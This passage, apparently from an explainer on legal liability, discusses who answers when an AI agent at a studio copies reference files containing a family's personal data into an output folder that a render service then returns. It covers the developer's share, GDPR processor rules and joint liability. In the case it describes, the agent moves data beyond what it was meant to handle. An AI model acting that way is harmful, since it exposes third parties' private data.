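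The developer could not see that arrangement, and its share of the responsibility would depend on facts that the family might struggle to obtain, such as whether it had promised that the agent would never copy reference files into an output folder, or had received many reports of this fault without disclosing them. Its contract with the studio might limit what it owes the studio, but the family never agreed to that contract.

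The render service may have done exactly what the studio paid for. Under the GDPR it would probably be a "processor", which handles personal data on someone else's instructions. It would be liable only if it broke the rules for processors or went against the studio's lawful instructions. For example, if it had agreed to return only finished frames, sending back the whole folder could make it partly responsible.

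The family could then claim the full compensation from either company. If a court awarded €6,000 and the studio had gone bankrupt, the render service might have to pay all of it, even if it was responsible for only a tenth of the harm. It could demand the other €5,400 from the studio, but would probably recover little. A small render service therefore has a reason to ask about other companies' insurance before accepting jobs from their agents.
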